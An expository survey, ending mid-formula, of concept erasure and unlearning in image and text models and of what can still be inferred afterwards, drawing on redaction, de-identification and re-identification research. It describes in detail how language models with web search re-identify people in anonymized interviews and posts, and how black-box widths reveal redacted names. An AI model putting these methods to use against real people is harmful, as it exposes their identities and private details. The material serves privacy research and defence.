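# What can still be inferred after a concept is erased from a generative model

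## What concept erasure removes and what can still be inferred

Concept erasure changes a trained generative model so that it stops producing or using a chosen concept, such as an object, an artistic style, a person's face or a fact. Developers use it to keep image models from drawing nudity or imitating living artists, and to keep text models from repeating personal data or passages of copyrighted books. For text models, it is usually called unlearning, and the aim is more often to undo the influence of particular training data. The target is whatever the developer wants to remove. The base model is the model before the change, and the erased model is the model after it.

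Instead of erasing a concept, developers can retrain the model on filtered data, but this is expensive and only partly effective. Training version 2.0 of the image generator Stable Diffusion on data filtered to exclude explicit images took 150,000 GPU-hours. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested it on a benchmark of 4,703 risky prompts and counted 417 pictures with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from the earlier version 1.4.

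Erasure resembles redaction, the blacking-out of names in court papers and government files. Redaction has a poor record, as readers have worked out missing names both from the surrounding text and from the black bars themselves. Experiments can test whether erased models fail in the same two ways, but understanding those experiments requires some idea of where a model stores what it has learned.

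### How a prompt becomes a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. Developers add random noise to captioned images, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network typically about fifty times, subtracting a little of the predicted noise at each step. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, then decodes the result.

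The prompt enters the network through cross-attention layers. A text encoder turns the words into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. In each cross-attention layer, one matrix converts an embedding into a "key" and another converts it into a "value". The network computes a "query" from each region of the half-finished image, compares it with the keys, and mixes in the values whose keys match best. The word "dog" therefore acts mostly on the region where a dog is taking shape. Since the words of the prompt reach the image through these two matrices, editing the matrices is a natural way to erase a concept.

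Most systems also strengthen the prompt by a trick called guidance. At each step the software makes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(x_t) + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)\,], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

Here $x_t$ is the half-finished image, $c$ is the prompt and $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. The bracket is the prompt's own contribution.

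### Where a language model keeps a fact

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text so far, using facts that are encoded in its weights, not written out as sentences. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the fact that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. Many of the weights are in blocks of artificial neurons called MLPs. When the text mentions the bridge, a neuron representing the bridge becomes active, and a single large weight can pass that activity to a neuron representing "in San Francisco", which makes the matching words more likely. Real models are messier, and they store facts in different places. In GPT-type models the early MLP layers store much of this information, whereas Qwen models rely more on attention layers, according to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*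 (2025).

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database. The same weights store many facts, so no one can identify a separate entry for each fact.

### The main methods of erasure

The method of Gandikota and colleagues, called ESD for Erased Stable Diffusion, turns guidance against the concept. A frozen copy of the base model makes two noise predictions for a half-finished picture, one with the target's name as the prompt and one with no prompt. The developer then fine-tunes a second copy until, when prompted with the name, it outputs

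$$\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_t)\,]$$

The bracketed term is the same as before, but its sign is flipped, so the prompt "Van Gogh" now pushes the picture away from Van Gogh. Training takes 1,000 small updates and needs no image collection, because the base model supplies the material. The effect depends heavily on which weights the developer tunes. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt contains his name. ESD-u changes the other layers and also removes aspects of his style from pictures in many other styles. This is a drawback when erasing an artist's style but useful when erasing nudity, which can appear under prompts that never mention it. The 2023 paper claimed that users could not circumvent the edit even with access to the weights, but later tests disproved this. *When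 Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that can still draw a concept but are steered away from it from models that can no longer draw it.

Unified Concept Editing, or UCE, skips training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, solve directly for a new key or value matrix $W$:

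$$\min_W \sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

To erase the style of the illustrator Kelly McKernan, the developer takes the embedding of that name as $c_i$ and the embedding of the word "art" as $c_i^{*}$. The first sum makes the name produce the output that "art" used to produce. The second keeps the outputs for a list $P$ of other concepts as they were. This problem has an exact solution that takes under a minute to compute. The method works for about 100 artists at once. On FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, the original model scored 14.5, the model with 100 artists erased scored 15.1, and the model with 500 erased scored 72.4. UCE changes only the two matrices, so the parts of the model that produce the style remain, but the name no longer activates them. Both methods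 are still common baselines, for instance in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026).

For text models, the simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training takes small steps that lower the model's loss, which is roughly how unlikely the model rates the training text. Gradient ascent takes steps in the opposite direction on the forget set, the examples to be removed, in the hope of undoing what the model learned from them. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested this on TOFU, a benchmark of synthetic biographies of 200 invented authors, and the model degenerated into gibberish. This happens because the loss has no upper limit, and an example the model can no longer reproduce still changes the model as much as one it has not yet forgotten.

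Their replacement, NPO, minimizes the following quantity, averaged over the forget set:

$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{base}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The two probabilities are those that the model being trained and the base model assign to the unwanted answer, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes unlikely. With $\beta = 1$, the weight is less than a fifth once the answer has dropped to a tenth of its original probability. Methods of this kind, combined with ordinary training on the retain set (the examples to keep), gave reasonable results when forgetting half of TOFU, whereas earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. However, the formula doesn't stop the probability from falling below the level it would have in a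 model that had never seen the biography, so an answer can end up suspiciously improbable.

Inference-time suppression leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model runs. Safe Latent Diffusion, for example, steers each denoising step away from an unwanted concept. Other systems filter prompts or outputs, or add hidden instructions before the user's text. Stable Diffusion's original filter returned a black image when it detected explicit content, but users could switch it off because the code was public. Such a filter must also contain some representation of what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues observe that a system that can screen out Spiderman has very likely learned from Spiderman material somewhere.

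### What an outsider might learn

Suppose a developer trains a text model on the 200 TOFU biographies and then erases one author. An outsider might try to recover the erased content itself, such as the birthplace given in the biography. In attribute inference, the outsider guesses something the biography never states, such as the author's religion, from the birthplace and the family's names. In membership inference, the outsider already has a particular biography and tries to determine whether it was in the training data or, more specifically, in the forget set. In target identification, the outsider tries to determine which of the 200 authors the developer erased.

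The information that can be inferred after erasure can be completely different from the information that was erased. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) describes a provider who erases a small number of people from an image model for privacy reasons. If the base model is public, anyone can still use it to generate images of those people, so the erased model exposes no new likenesses. However, it may reveal whom the provider chose to protect. Revealing membership in a group can itself be harmful. For example, if a hospital trained a model on its patients' records, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they were a patient.

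What an outsider can infer about an erased concept depends on their access to the model. Black-box access lets them send inputs and see outputs. White-box access also gives them the weights and internal activations, which anyone can get if the model is published for download. Deng and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights of both the base model and the erased model, plus a vocabulary of ordinary words, and who never generates an image. Because it needs the weights, this attack would be impossible against a hosted service.

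### Two standards of success

A reference model is a model trained from the start without the target. Under the reference-model standard, erasure succeeds if nobody can tell the erased model from a reference model. This standard dominates the technical literature on unlearning, where retraining from scratch is often called the "gold standard". (The NPO paper uses "reference model" for the model before unlearning, which is the base model here.) Two training runs on identical data produce different models, so a fair test compares the erased model with the range of models that retraining might have produced.

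Under the other definition, the no-advantage standard, erasure succeeds if access to the erased model doesn't help an observer guess the target. Someone who would guess correctly with probability $q$ from public information alone should still guess correctly with probability $q$, or very nearly, when given the model. This standard applies to any of the four kinds of inference. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, discuss a stricter definition, under which third parties cannot tell whether a user, Alice, asked for deletion or never used the service. They object that no public bulletin board could satisfy it, because other people saw Alice's posts before she withdrew them.

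Some formal definitions of erasure require less than they seem to. Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) require the model's pictures to have the same distribution whether or not the prompt contains the concept (*Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*). A model that drew a dog in response to every prompt would meet this requirement for "dog". The requirement also doesn't cover the model's weights.

A model can satisfy the reference-model standard but fail the no-advantage standard. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so it is effectively a reference model for that material. When Bogen and colleagues prompted it with "Mickey Mouse", it still produced a recognizable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures include people's own photographs from places like Disney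 World. They also describe a hypothetical case in which a developer deletes a person's records and retrains a model from scratch. A user then enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model produces sensitive information about the person's health based on the records of similar people, without having trained on the deleted records.

The reverse case is a language model that answers "I don't know" to every question. A single query distinguishes it from a reference model, but its answers don't help an observer guess anything. Gradient ascent run until the model collapses comes close to this, because gibberish on every subject doesn't reveal which author was erased, at least to an observer with black-box access. An observer who could compare the weights before and after might learn more. A model that answers questions about 199 authors and refuses only on the remaining one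 is worse than either. It fails both standards, because the refusal distinguishes it from the reference model and identifies the erased author.

Which standard matters depends on the complaint. Bogen and colleagues note that someone who objects to a company using their data without consent may not mind inferences drawn from data that other people agreed to share. Someone worried about what strangers can find out will care very much about those inferences.

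### The comparison with redaction

Redaction can fail because the context determines the missing item. In one court deposition, the names were blacked out but the alphabetical index was left in. The index showed a redacted word between "airport" and "alcohol" and another between "depth" and "describe", and the two words appeared consecutively on the same four pages. From this, reporters at Slate deduced a first name and a surname (Above the Law, 2020). *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measured the problem on 514 real texts, mostly corporate and government emails, using a list of 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from them. When language models masked only the offending words and phrases, between 36% and 52% of the sensitive statements could no longer be inferred, depending on the model, but the rest could still be inferred from the context. Letting the models rewrite the text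 removed more of the sensitive statements, but the most secure result, which removed 81% of them, kept only 38% of the harmless ones.

A removal can also leave traces that reveal what was removed. In the Times New Roman font that Microsoft Word uses, no other letter is as wide as "m", while "l" has the same width as "i", "j" and "t". A black box exactly as wide as one "m" therefore identifies the letter, and a box over an "l" leaves four candidates. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, found that most redaction tools preserve the width of what they remove. Word's PDF export also slightly shifts the letters further along the line by amounts that depend on the deleted text. The remaining traces could supply up to 15.9 of the 19.6 bits needed to identify a first name and surname from a voter register, enough for a correct guess 38% of the time.

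Language models can leave a more obvious trace when they edit text. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, gave six models drafting tasks in which the user withdrew an item before delivery. About half of the finished texts mentioned the change, and a reader who saw nothing else could recover the item from about 13% of them. Recovery nearly always depended on the sentence about the edit. In a set of 1,239 texts, deleting that sentence cut the number of recoveries from 303 to 24, while deleting another sentence of similar length left 293.

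Both failures have plausible counterparts in an erased model. Erasing a painter's name leaves the painter's subjects, period and imitators as contextual evidence. A UCE edit changes the weights by an amount computed from the embedding of the erased name, so the change is a removal trace, like the width of the black box over a redacted name.

The comparison with a redacted page may be imperfect. The page contains a fixed set of clues, and the reader does all the inferring, but a model generalizes and may itself produce a finished face or a diagnosis from a few details in a prompt. Erasure is also less precise than blacking out a name, because an edit aimed at one concept usually disturbs related ones. A change in the model's behaviour on some concept therefore does not prove that the developer targeted it, as Deng and colleagues point out.

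Context is also harder to trace in a model than on a bulletin board. Cohen and colleagues give the example of Bob, who reposts Alice's posts under his own name. Deleting everything Alice posted leaves Bob's copies up, and anyone can find them on the board. Once a model has trained on the board, Alice and Bob have both influenced its weights, and there is no copy to find.

Finally, the person running a test may supply the answer in the input. A prompt can contain much of the information the developer removed, and an image model given three quarters of a picture may infer the rest from the part it was given. The natural control is to give a reference model the same input. If it does equally well, the completion is not evidence that the target survived erasure, although the observer has still learned the target.

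## Re-identifying people in de-identified text

De-identification means removing the details that show whom a text is about. Hospitals do it before sharing patients' notes, courts before publishing judgments, and technology companies before releasing records of how people use their products. Like concept erasure, it removes selected information and leaves the rest in place. It is easier to test, though, because testers often know the missing name and can check whether anyone recovers it.

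### Removing names and identifiers

Direct identifiers, such as names, phone numbers and home addresses, identify a person on their own. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) defines quasi-identifiers as details that don't single anyone out alone but may do so in combination. Ages, workplaces and the dates of events are typical examples.

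Software can find direct identifiers with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, by matching written patterns. Named-entity recognition, in which a trained model labels the names of people, places and organizations, catches many of the rest. Newer systems ask a language model to replace each identifier with a placeholder. For American health records, the usual checklist is the "Safe Harbor" rule in the privacy law HIPAA, which lists 18 categories to remove. Meeting such a legal test doesn't by itself show that nobody can identify the patient.

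Even this first step is less complete than published scores suggest. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI …* (2026; PHI means protected health information), Palacios, Neeley and colleagues tested eight language models and two purpose-built programs on 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. Three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. Stanford's TiDE program removed 75.9% of them, though it ran without its usual list of patients' real details. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model with the best overall balance, removed 96.0%. Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed, 61 were local ones, mostly abbreviations like "TCH" for the hospital and the names of its buildings. The 18 categories alone give a model no basis for treating "TCH" as a clue to where a child was treated. Adding four kinds of local identifier to the instructions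 cut the 61 misses to 13, but the team had based those additions on errors in these same notes.

The annotators had missed some of the same things. The language models removed 414 pieces of text that the annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted each one as a mistake. An expert checked 49 of them, and all 49 were real identifiers. The team then marked the newly found terms throughout the ten notes with the largest disagreements. This raised the number of identifiers in those notes from 1,531 to 1,758 and lowered the share that Sonnet removed with its basic instructions from 97.2% to 84.7%. Because the ten notes were chosen for their disagreements, they can't be used to estimate a rate for the other ninety. The recount also covered only terms that some model had flagged, so it left out any identifier that both the annotators and the models missed.

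### Why the remaining details identify people

Suppose a text contains no direct identifiers but still shows its author's sex, year of birth, district and occupation, and that the author lives in a country of 10 million people. Half the population shares the author's sex, 1 in 80 the birth year, 1 in 1,000 the district and 1 in 500 the occupation. If these details are independent, the expected number of other people who match all four by chance is

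$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{80} \times \tfrac{1}{1{,}000} \times \tfrac{1}{500} = 0.125$$

or about 0.13. The chance that nobody else matches is then about 88%. The same sum can be done in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one person out of 10 million takes 23.3 bits, and the four details supply 26.3.

Real details are rarely independent, so the correct fraction for each one is its share among people who already match the others, which can differ greatly from its share in the whole country. In a mining district of 10,000 people, about 63 are men born in the given year. If a fifth of those men work in the mine, "miner" leaves around 12 matches, a hundred times the estimate above. A marine biologist among the 63 is almost certainly the only match. On average across the population, dependent details narrow the search less than the simple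 multiplication implies, because each partly repeats what the others reveal, but people with unusual combinations are easier to find than it implies.

A unique combination of details identifies someone only if an observer can look it up. Palacios and colleagues describe a case in which Washington State released hospital discharge records without names or addresses, and news reports about 81 named patients were enough to match 35 of them each to a single record. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, measured how much easier people are to identify as small details accumulate. They took 9,781 Reddit users who discuss films, split each user's posts into two profiles by forum, and had language models match the profiles using only the films and opinions mentioned. With one match in ten allowed to be wrong, the models matched 3.1% of users whose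 two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

The surrounding text can also reveal the masked words themselves. Charpentier and Lison had a small language model fill in the masked identifiers in 127 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, using a library of background documents. With general material, such as court summaries and legal reports, it restored 15.3% of them exactly. It did better on quasi-identifiers (16.2%) than on direct identifiers (6.6%), presumably because a place or date is easier to infer from context than a surname. When the library contained the original judgments, it restored 57.2%, but this figure mostly measures how well the system finds the right document and copies from it. The 15.3% may also be too high, because the general library included articles that another model had written from the original judgments.

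### What web search adds

Identifying people used to take a skilled investigator hours. *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how well language models do it with and without a search engine. The study used 822 people who had publicly answered questions on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and linked to pages about themselves. A language model turned facts from those pages into invented interviews about using AI at work, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. About half of the collected facts remained in the interviews, stated or implied. Human judges distinguished the invented interviews from real ones with 49.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

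Wen and Li then told models in 15 configurations to name each interviewee. The best five, all with web search, got between 47.0% and 48.3% right. Without search, three models with downloadable weights (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash) still named between 15% and 28% from what they had learned in training. The logs show that in 22.4% of the interviews, Kimi K3 typed the correct name into a query before any search result could have supplied it. In another 19.1%, it did so only after the name had appeared in the search results. When Wen and Li reran these interviews without search, Kimi K3 still got 81% of the first group right but only 25% of the second.

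When the models failed to identify someone, it was usually because their searches had not found the person. The correct name appeared in the search results for at most 53.3% of interviews, but when it did appear, the models picked it 91.2% of the time. Wrong answers were common, and a model that overlooked a correct name in its results usually named some other real person instead. The models' confidence ratings were fairly reliable, however. For the six strongest configurations, between 18% and 45% of all names offered were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked as high confidence. An observer who needs to identify only some of the people can therefore use the high-confidence answers and be right nearly every time.

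The rates don't apply to the general public, since everyone in the sample had chosen to discuss themselves online. They also varied widely by occupation, with a configuration confidently and correctly naming 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors. A professor's publications are indexed and have few authors, whereas a whole cast shares a film credit. The actors' interviews also happened to contain fewer of the collected facts, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

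Lermen and colleagues found similar results with real posts. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave a summary of each user's posts to a language model with web search. The model identified 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the remaining quarter or so. This cost one to four dollars per person. People who link to their professional profile are not trying very hard to stay anonymous, and the researchers accept that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

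Error rates also depend on how many of the people being sought can be found at all. Let $\pi$ be the share of them who appear among the candidates. The system matches a fraction $T$ of these people correctly and a fraction $F$ to the wrong candidate, and it wrongly names a candidate for a fraction $G$ of the people who aren't there. The share of its answers that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi F + (1-\pi)\,G}$$

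With made-up values of 50% for $T$, 2% for $F$ and 1% for $G$, 96% of the answers are correct when everyone has a match, but only 33% are when one person in a hundred does. A system can raise this share by answering less often. In a test that split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later parts, Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system could keep 90% of its answers correct even if only 1 person in 10,000 had a match, and still find about 9% of the people who had one.

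### Interviews with real people

Three studies tried to identify people in the Anthropic Interviewer dataset. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had an AI interview 1,250 professionals about their work and published the transcripts with some details removed. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, matched scientists' descriptions of specific research projects to published papers. According to Lermen and colleagues, this identified 6 of 24 scientists. They ran their own system on 33 scientists who had talked about past research, and it produced 11 names. They judged 9 to be right, and the other 2 conflicted with something in the transcript.

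Both studies had picked out the transcripts most likely to be re-identified, so the rate of a quarter doesn't apply to all the interviewees. The 9 identifications are about 7% of the 125 scientists in the dataset. Wen and Li searched all 1,250 transcripts and ended up with 43 matches, or 3.4%. Their first pass had produced 61 confident identifications of individuals. They kept a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs, which removes random mistakes but not a mistake that the model makes every time. None of these studies could check its matches with the interviewees. The matches are plausible and several rest on detailed evidence, but nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly how many are correct.

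### What masking and rewriting protect

Wen and Li also tested defences on 143 of their invented interviews, all of which at least one configuration had already solved. Without a defence, the average success rate across 12 configurations was 75.1%. Masking named entities with Microsoft's Presidio program lowered it only to 62.0%, and at least one configuration still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases with no name to mask, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered the average to 34.2%, but some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still identified the correct person. False details also make an interview less useful to researchers.

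The largest drop, to 21.6%, came from leaving the interviews unchanged and instructing the models not to identify anyone. This protection is much weaker than it appears. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Gemini 3.1 Pro never gave a correct name under this instruction, but it retrieved the correct name for 62% of the interviews, and nearly all its refusals described the person in detail. An observer running their own model can also leave the instruction out.

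Having a language model rewrite the text offers more protection than masking, but makes the text less useful. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, compared methods on 53 real transcripts from the Anthropic dataset whose interviewees they had been able to identify. Three language models with web search then tried to identify the interviewees from the altered transcripts. To measure usefulness, the researchers paired facts about each interviewee with findings that an analyst would draw from the interview, and counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover.

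| Method | People identified, out of 53 (range over three models) | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting until a model can infer little | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, mild | 4–10 | 59.3% |
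| Random word replacement, strong | 0 | 0.0% |

The detailed instructions, which covered what to preserve as well as what to change, protected fewer people than the minimal ones. AURA, the researchers' own method, first uses a model with web search to list the details that might identify the person. It then rewrites only the passages containing those details and picks the version that leaks least. Its privacy advantage seems to come from that tailored list. With a standard list of eight attributes, such as age and occupation, it protected about as many people as repeated rewriting but kept somewhat more useful content. The random replacement methods are the only ones here with a mathematical guarantee, called differential privacy, which limits how much the output can depend on any one word, but the setting that defeated every search also destroyed the text.

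Jeon and colleagues found the same trade-off in their RedacBench experiments. Their most secure result came from having GPT-5-mini rewrite its own output, but this second pass lost a further 20% of the harmless statements while removing a further 18% of the sensitive ones. Results like AURA's also become outdated as models improve, and nobody can withdraw a transcript that has already been published. GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42% of the people in Wen and Li's 143 unmasked interviews, while GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95%.

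### The width of a blacked-out name

The second way redaction can fail, through the width of the black box, applies to whole words as well as single letters. In Times New Roman, "martian", "templar" and "mineral" are all 6,256 font units wide, while "cat" is 2,387. If "martian" is under a black box, the width of the gap rules out "cat" but can't distinguish "martian" from "templar" or "mineral". Bland and colleagues wrote software that takes a list of candidate words and discards those that wouldn't fit.

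Even the better redaction tools are vulnerable to this method. Some tools have a simpler flaw. They draw a box over the text but leave the text in the file. Two of the 11 tools that Bland and colleagues examined did this, and the National Security Archive reports that readers could undo some redactions in the US Justice Department's Epstein files by copying and pasting. The PDF Association, an industry body, considers black boxes the appropriate way to redact when done correctly. A correctly applied box deletes the text but usually leaves the gap at its original width.

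How much a reader can infer from the width depends on the font and on what the reader already knows. Bland and colleagues simulated redactions of American surnames. In a typewriter-style font, where all letters are equally wide, the gap shows only the number of letters and supplies 2.9 of the 17.2 bits needed to pick one surname from a list of 151,671. In Times New Roman it supplies 8.2 bits, which cuts the list to roughly 500. A reader who then guesses the most common surname that fits is right 28% of the time. The slight letter shifts that Microsoft Word adds raise this to 53–59%, depending on the version. Country names are far easier to identify because there are so few of them. Even if all are equally likely, a reader can identify the right one from the width alone about three times in four.

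Results on real government files were more modest. Of 769 vulnerable redactions of names in two collections, the software narrowed only three to a single candidate. In the larger collection, of files released under freedom-of-information law, a median of 494 candidates remained from a list of about 7 million. For more than half of that collection's redactions, no name on the list fitted. If the true name is missing from the list, a wrong one may fit by coincidence, so the authors describe the method as ruling candidates out. The method becomes dangerous when other information has already made the list short, for example when the hidden name must belong to a member of Congress.

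Turning the page into an image makes the width of a redacted name harder to measure precisely, but the width still narrows down the possible names. In a test with 235,560 names, exact widths sorted them into 2,017 groups, and scanning at 300 dots per inch reduced this to 252. Replacing the name with meaningless text before creating the PDF, as the US National Security Agency recommends, is more reliable because the width of the gap then doesn't depend on the name.

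### What carries over to an erased model

Anyone with a list of candidates can narrow it by combining details, whether those come from a document or from a model's outputs. The subjects and period that remain after a painter's name is erased work as quasi-identifiers, and a test that uses only the name would miss them. The clinical study gives reason to distrust such tests when the same people choose what to erase and what to test, because anything they overlook will be missing from both lists and the score will look too good. The privacy instruction in Wen and Li's experiment closely resembles inference-time suppression, since both can stop a system from giving an answer without removing its ability to produce it.

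Comparing results with and without search also suggests a way to apply the no-advantage standard, which is to test the same observer with and without the erased model. This matters because the observer may also have another language model that can readily supply information about the target.

Re-identification rates for text do not carry over to erased models. Erasure tends to disturb related concepts, so some of the context may disappear along with the target, and only tests on erased models can show how much remains. Unlike a name, which has one correct answer, a painter's style or a kind of object has no sharp boundary, so experimenters must decide in advance what counts as recovering it.

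Claims about removal traces also need separate evidence. The width of a redacted gap is informative because the same word in the same font always has the same width, which anyone can calculate for every candidate. UCE edits are similarly predictable, but fine-tuning with ESD or gradient ascent depends on random choices during training, so erasing the same target can produce different weights each time. Evidence from document redaction can't show whether those weights still have enough in common to distinguish one target from another.

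## Predicting a deleted attribute from its correlates

A reader who can't name the person a text is about may still be able to tell that person's gender, race or age. Researchers test for this by deleting the words that state the attribute, training a classifier on the remaining text and checking whether it guesses better than chance. Gender and race are harder to remove than a name, because many ordinary words are slightly more common in texts about one group than another.

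### Gender in biographies

In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 short online biographies of people in 28 occupations to find out whether software that guesses occupations treats men and women differently, and whether hiding gender would help. They deleted the person's first name and eleven words that mark gender, such as "she", "his" and "mrs", from each biography.

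Classifiers trained on 42,000 of the scrubbed biographies could still predict gender better than chance. The sample had 1,000 biographies of men and 1,000 of women from each of 21 occupations, so a classifier couldn't do well just by guessing that surgeons are men. A logistic regression that saw only which words appeared in a biography identified gender correctly 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

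Part of this result is due to a short deletion list. The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female", and a stricter list would have included some of those words. But many other words also correlated with gender, and De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that deleting all of them would not be feasible. The occupation software also gave more weight to the word "women" when it was trained on scrubbed text than when it was trained on text that included pronouns.

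### Race in nursing notes

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, ran a similar test on nursing notes about Black and White patients, 28,032 of them at a Boston hospital and 29,807 at one in New York. They removed words such as "Black", "Caucasian" and "African-American", and in New York also the neighbourhoods and area codes that suggested race. They then measured how well classifiers predicted race from the remaining text, using AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their best classifier, which combined logistic regression with decision trees, reached 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston figure only to 0.73.

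Some of the predictive words have a medical explanation. "Sickle", "asthma" and "hypertension" predicted Black patients, who have higher rates of these conditions. More troubling, "reddened", "bruising" and "pale" predicted White patients. Nurses should record these signs for everyone, so they may be missing them on darker skin. Among married women, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients but only 50% of Black patients.

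Adam and colleagues also showed ten notes to 42 physicians, who guessed the patient's race correctly 54% of the time. The researchers concluded that human experts can't detect what the models detect. Their choice of notes weakens the comparison. They had picked four that a model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would also have scored about half.

### Guesses by language models

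These classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples, but a general-purpose language model can make similar predictions without special training. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Llama-3.3-70B filtered out messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then predicted each user's details from the rest. The predictions were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found, and equals 1 when every prediction is correct. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always answering "India", the largest group, would score about 0.26 for country.

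The country score is probably the least surprising, because the filter didn't target place names and someone who writes in Portuguese is likely to be the Brazilian. The gender and age guesses followed stereotypes. The model tended to associate technical topics with men and contemporary interests with young people, so it misidentified half of the women as men and didn't correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Assuming that programmers are men gives the right answer only when the programmer is a man, and even then the model hasn't found evidence about that particular person.

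How well a model infers a deleted attribute depends heavily on the strength of the remaining clues. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 620 versions of 20 résumés for jobs in Sydney, changing only a section on activities and interests. Every version listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models could choose among five ethnic or cultural backgrounds or answer that they couldn't tell. They named the intended background 75.7% of the time overall. They always succeeded with explicit clues, but with the faintest ones, individual models succeeded between 8.6% and 69.0% of the time. A random pick among the five would be right 20% of the time. Because Chen and Xiao wrote the clues themselves, these figures don't measure how much a typical résumé reveals. The clues didn't noticeably affect hiring recommendations, and any common effect on the models' suitability scores was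 below 0.13 points out of 100.

Text written by a model can carry the same correlates. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) reports that a simple word-based classifier predicted patients' race better than chance from model-generated hospital summaries, although the summaries rarely mentioned race. The likely clues were other illnesses, medications, social history and patterns of care. The original summaries also contained race-associated clues.

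### Removing an attribute from an embedding

In research on text models, "concept erasure" has an older meaning. The developer edits the embeddings that the model computes from a text so that a classifier can no longer predict an attribute such as gender from them. The model's weights stay the same.

The best-known method is LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Let $X$ be the embedding and let $Z$ be 1 for women and 0 for men. A linear predictor multiplies each number in the embedding by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. *LEACE* (2023) proves that the following conditions are equivalent:

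$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=1] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=0] \iff \operatorname{Cov}(X,Z) = 0 \iff \text{no linear predictor of } Z \text{ beats the best constant}$$

"Beats" means achieving a lower expected loss, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if replacing several predictions with their average never increases the average penalty, as with squared error. This gives a short proof that equal means are enough. If we replace a linear predictor's predictions for all the women with their average, and do the same for the men, the loss can't go up. Because the predictor is linear, the average prediction for each group is its prediction at that group's mean embedding. If men and women have the same mean embedding, both groups get the same number, so a constant does at least as well as the original predictor.

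LEACE meets the condition by subtracting part of each embedding $x$:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]), \qquad W = \left(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\right)^{+}$$

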